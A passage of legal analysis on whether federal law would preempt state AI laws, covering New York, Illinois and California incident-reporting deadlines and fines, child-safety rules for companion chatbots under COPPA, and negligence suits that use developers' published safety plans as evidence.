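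The New York and Illinois reports are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, and the California and federal reports are due on Tuesday 16 March. If the company sends all four on Wednesday 3 March, it obeys every law. It cannot claim that compliance is impossible merely because it would have preferred to use all 15 days.

If the company waits until 16 March, it satisfies California and the Commerce Department but is twelve days late in New York and Illinois, which could each seek up to $1 million. If the company had already violated both states' acts, the combined maximum would be $6 million instead of $2 million. The gap between the deadlines might be wider, because California counts from the discovery of an incident, while the New York and Illinois deadlines can start as soon as the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

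These fines do not prove that New York's law is an obstacle. Congress may have chosen 15 days because it thought a shorter deadline too expensive to impose nationally, in which case New York could require a faster report under the reasoning in *Williamson*. A larger state fine would not by itself be strong evidence of an obstacle either.

Now suppose Congress stated in the federal statute that developers have 15 days so they can investigate first and avoid sending officials unreliable reports. New York's threat of a $1 million fine after 72 hours would push developers to report before they had finished investigating. A developer could then argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that the state had taken away something the federal rule deliberately allowed. It could make that argument even if it had met New York's deadline, because the argument is about how that deadline affects the federal scheme.

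New York would have a fairly good reply. Its initial report is short and confidential, and the developer can amend it after learning more, so notifying New York early need not stop the developer from completing a careful federal report. The reply would be weaker if Congress wanted nobody outside one federal agency to know about an incident until investigators had secured the evidence.

A promise of leniency would create a more serious conflict. Suppose Congress said that a developer who reported an incident within 15 days and repaired the fault "shall not be subject to a civil penalty for the timing of its report". New York could point out that the promise does not mention state penalties. But its fine would punish a developer for using the time Congress had offered in return for cooperation, and a court might well find that this frustrated the federal scheme. *Garcia* held that federal officials'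 enforcement preferences do not preempt state law, but that would not save the fine, because the leniency would come from the statute itself.

New York's legislature could reduce these conflicts by suspending the shorter deadline whenever a federal investigation requires secrecy. That would preserve early reporting in most cases without requiring the state to predict future federal statutes.

### Child safety and injury suits

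Some other state AI laws have a stronger defense against preemption. One example would be a law that forbids companies to offer sexual conversations with companion chatbots to users they know are children. States have protected children and consumers for far longer than they have collected reports on frontier models, so the presumption against preemption has a clearer basis. The law would also concern a finished product and its users inside the state.

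The first step is still necessary despite that history. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act regulates how online services collect personal information from children under 13, and it bars states from imposing inconsistent liability. The chatbot rule would probably survive because it concerns the conversations a company provides rather than how it collects data. An age-verification requirement would be more vulnerable if it made a company collect information in a way the federal act prohibits.

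A new federal disclosure statute about catastrophic risks would have little to do with the chatbot rule, so confidence that the rule would survive should be high in the first two situations. Confidence should be medium if federal law barred state rules on AI development, because a company might be able to comply with the chatbot rule only by retraining its model.

Courts decided injury claims over dangerous products long before legislatures regulated AI, and the Supreme Court has let such suits continue even where federal law controlled safety, as in *Silkwood*. By their terms, the New York and Illinois acts create no private right to sue over a violation, but all three frontier laws preserve existing remedies, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

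Federal law could make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft with that aim. But if Congress barred state rules on AI development without preserving common-law remedies, a claim that a developer should have trained its model differently would be harder to defend against preemption than a claim that it failed to warn users.

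A developer's published safety plan could become evidence in an injury lawsuit. The injured person might show the jury that the company had promised a certain test and then released the model without performing it. If Congress had displaced the state-law duty to follow the plan, the company would object that the lawsuit was enforcing that duty indirectly. The judge might still admit the plan as evidence of what the company knew about the danger, but tell the jury not to award damages solely because the company broke the plan.
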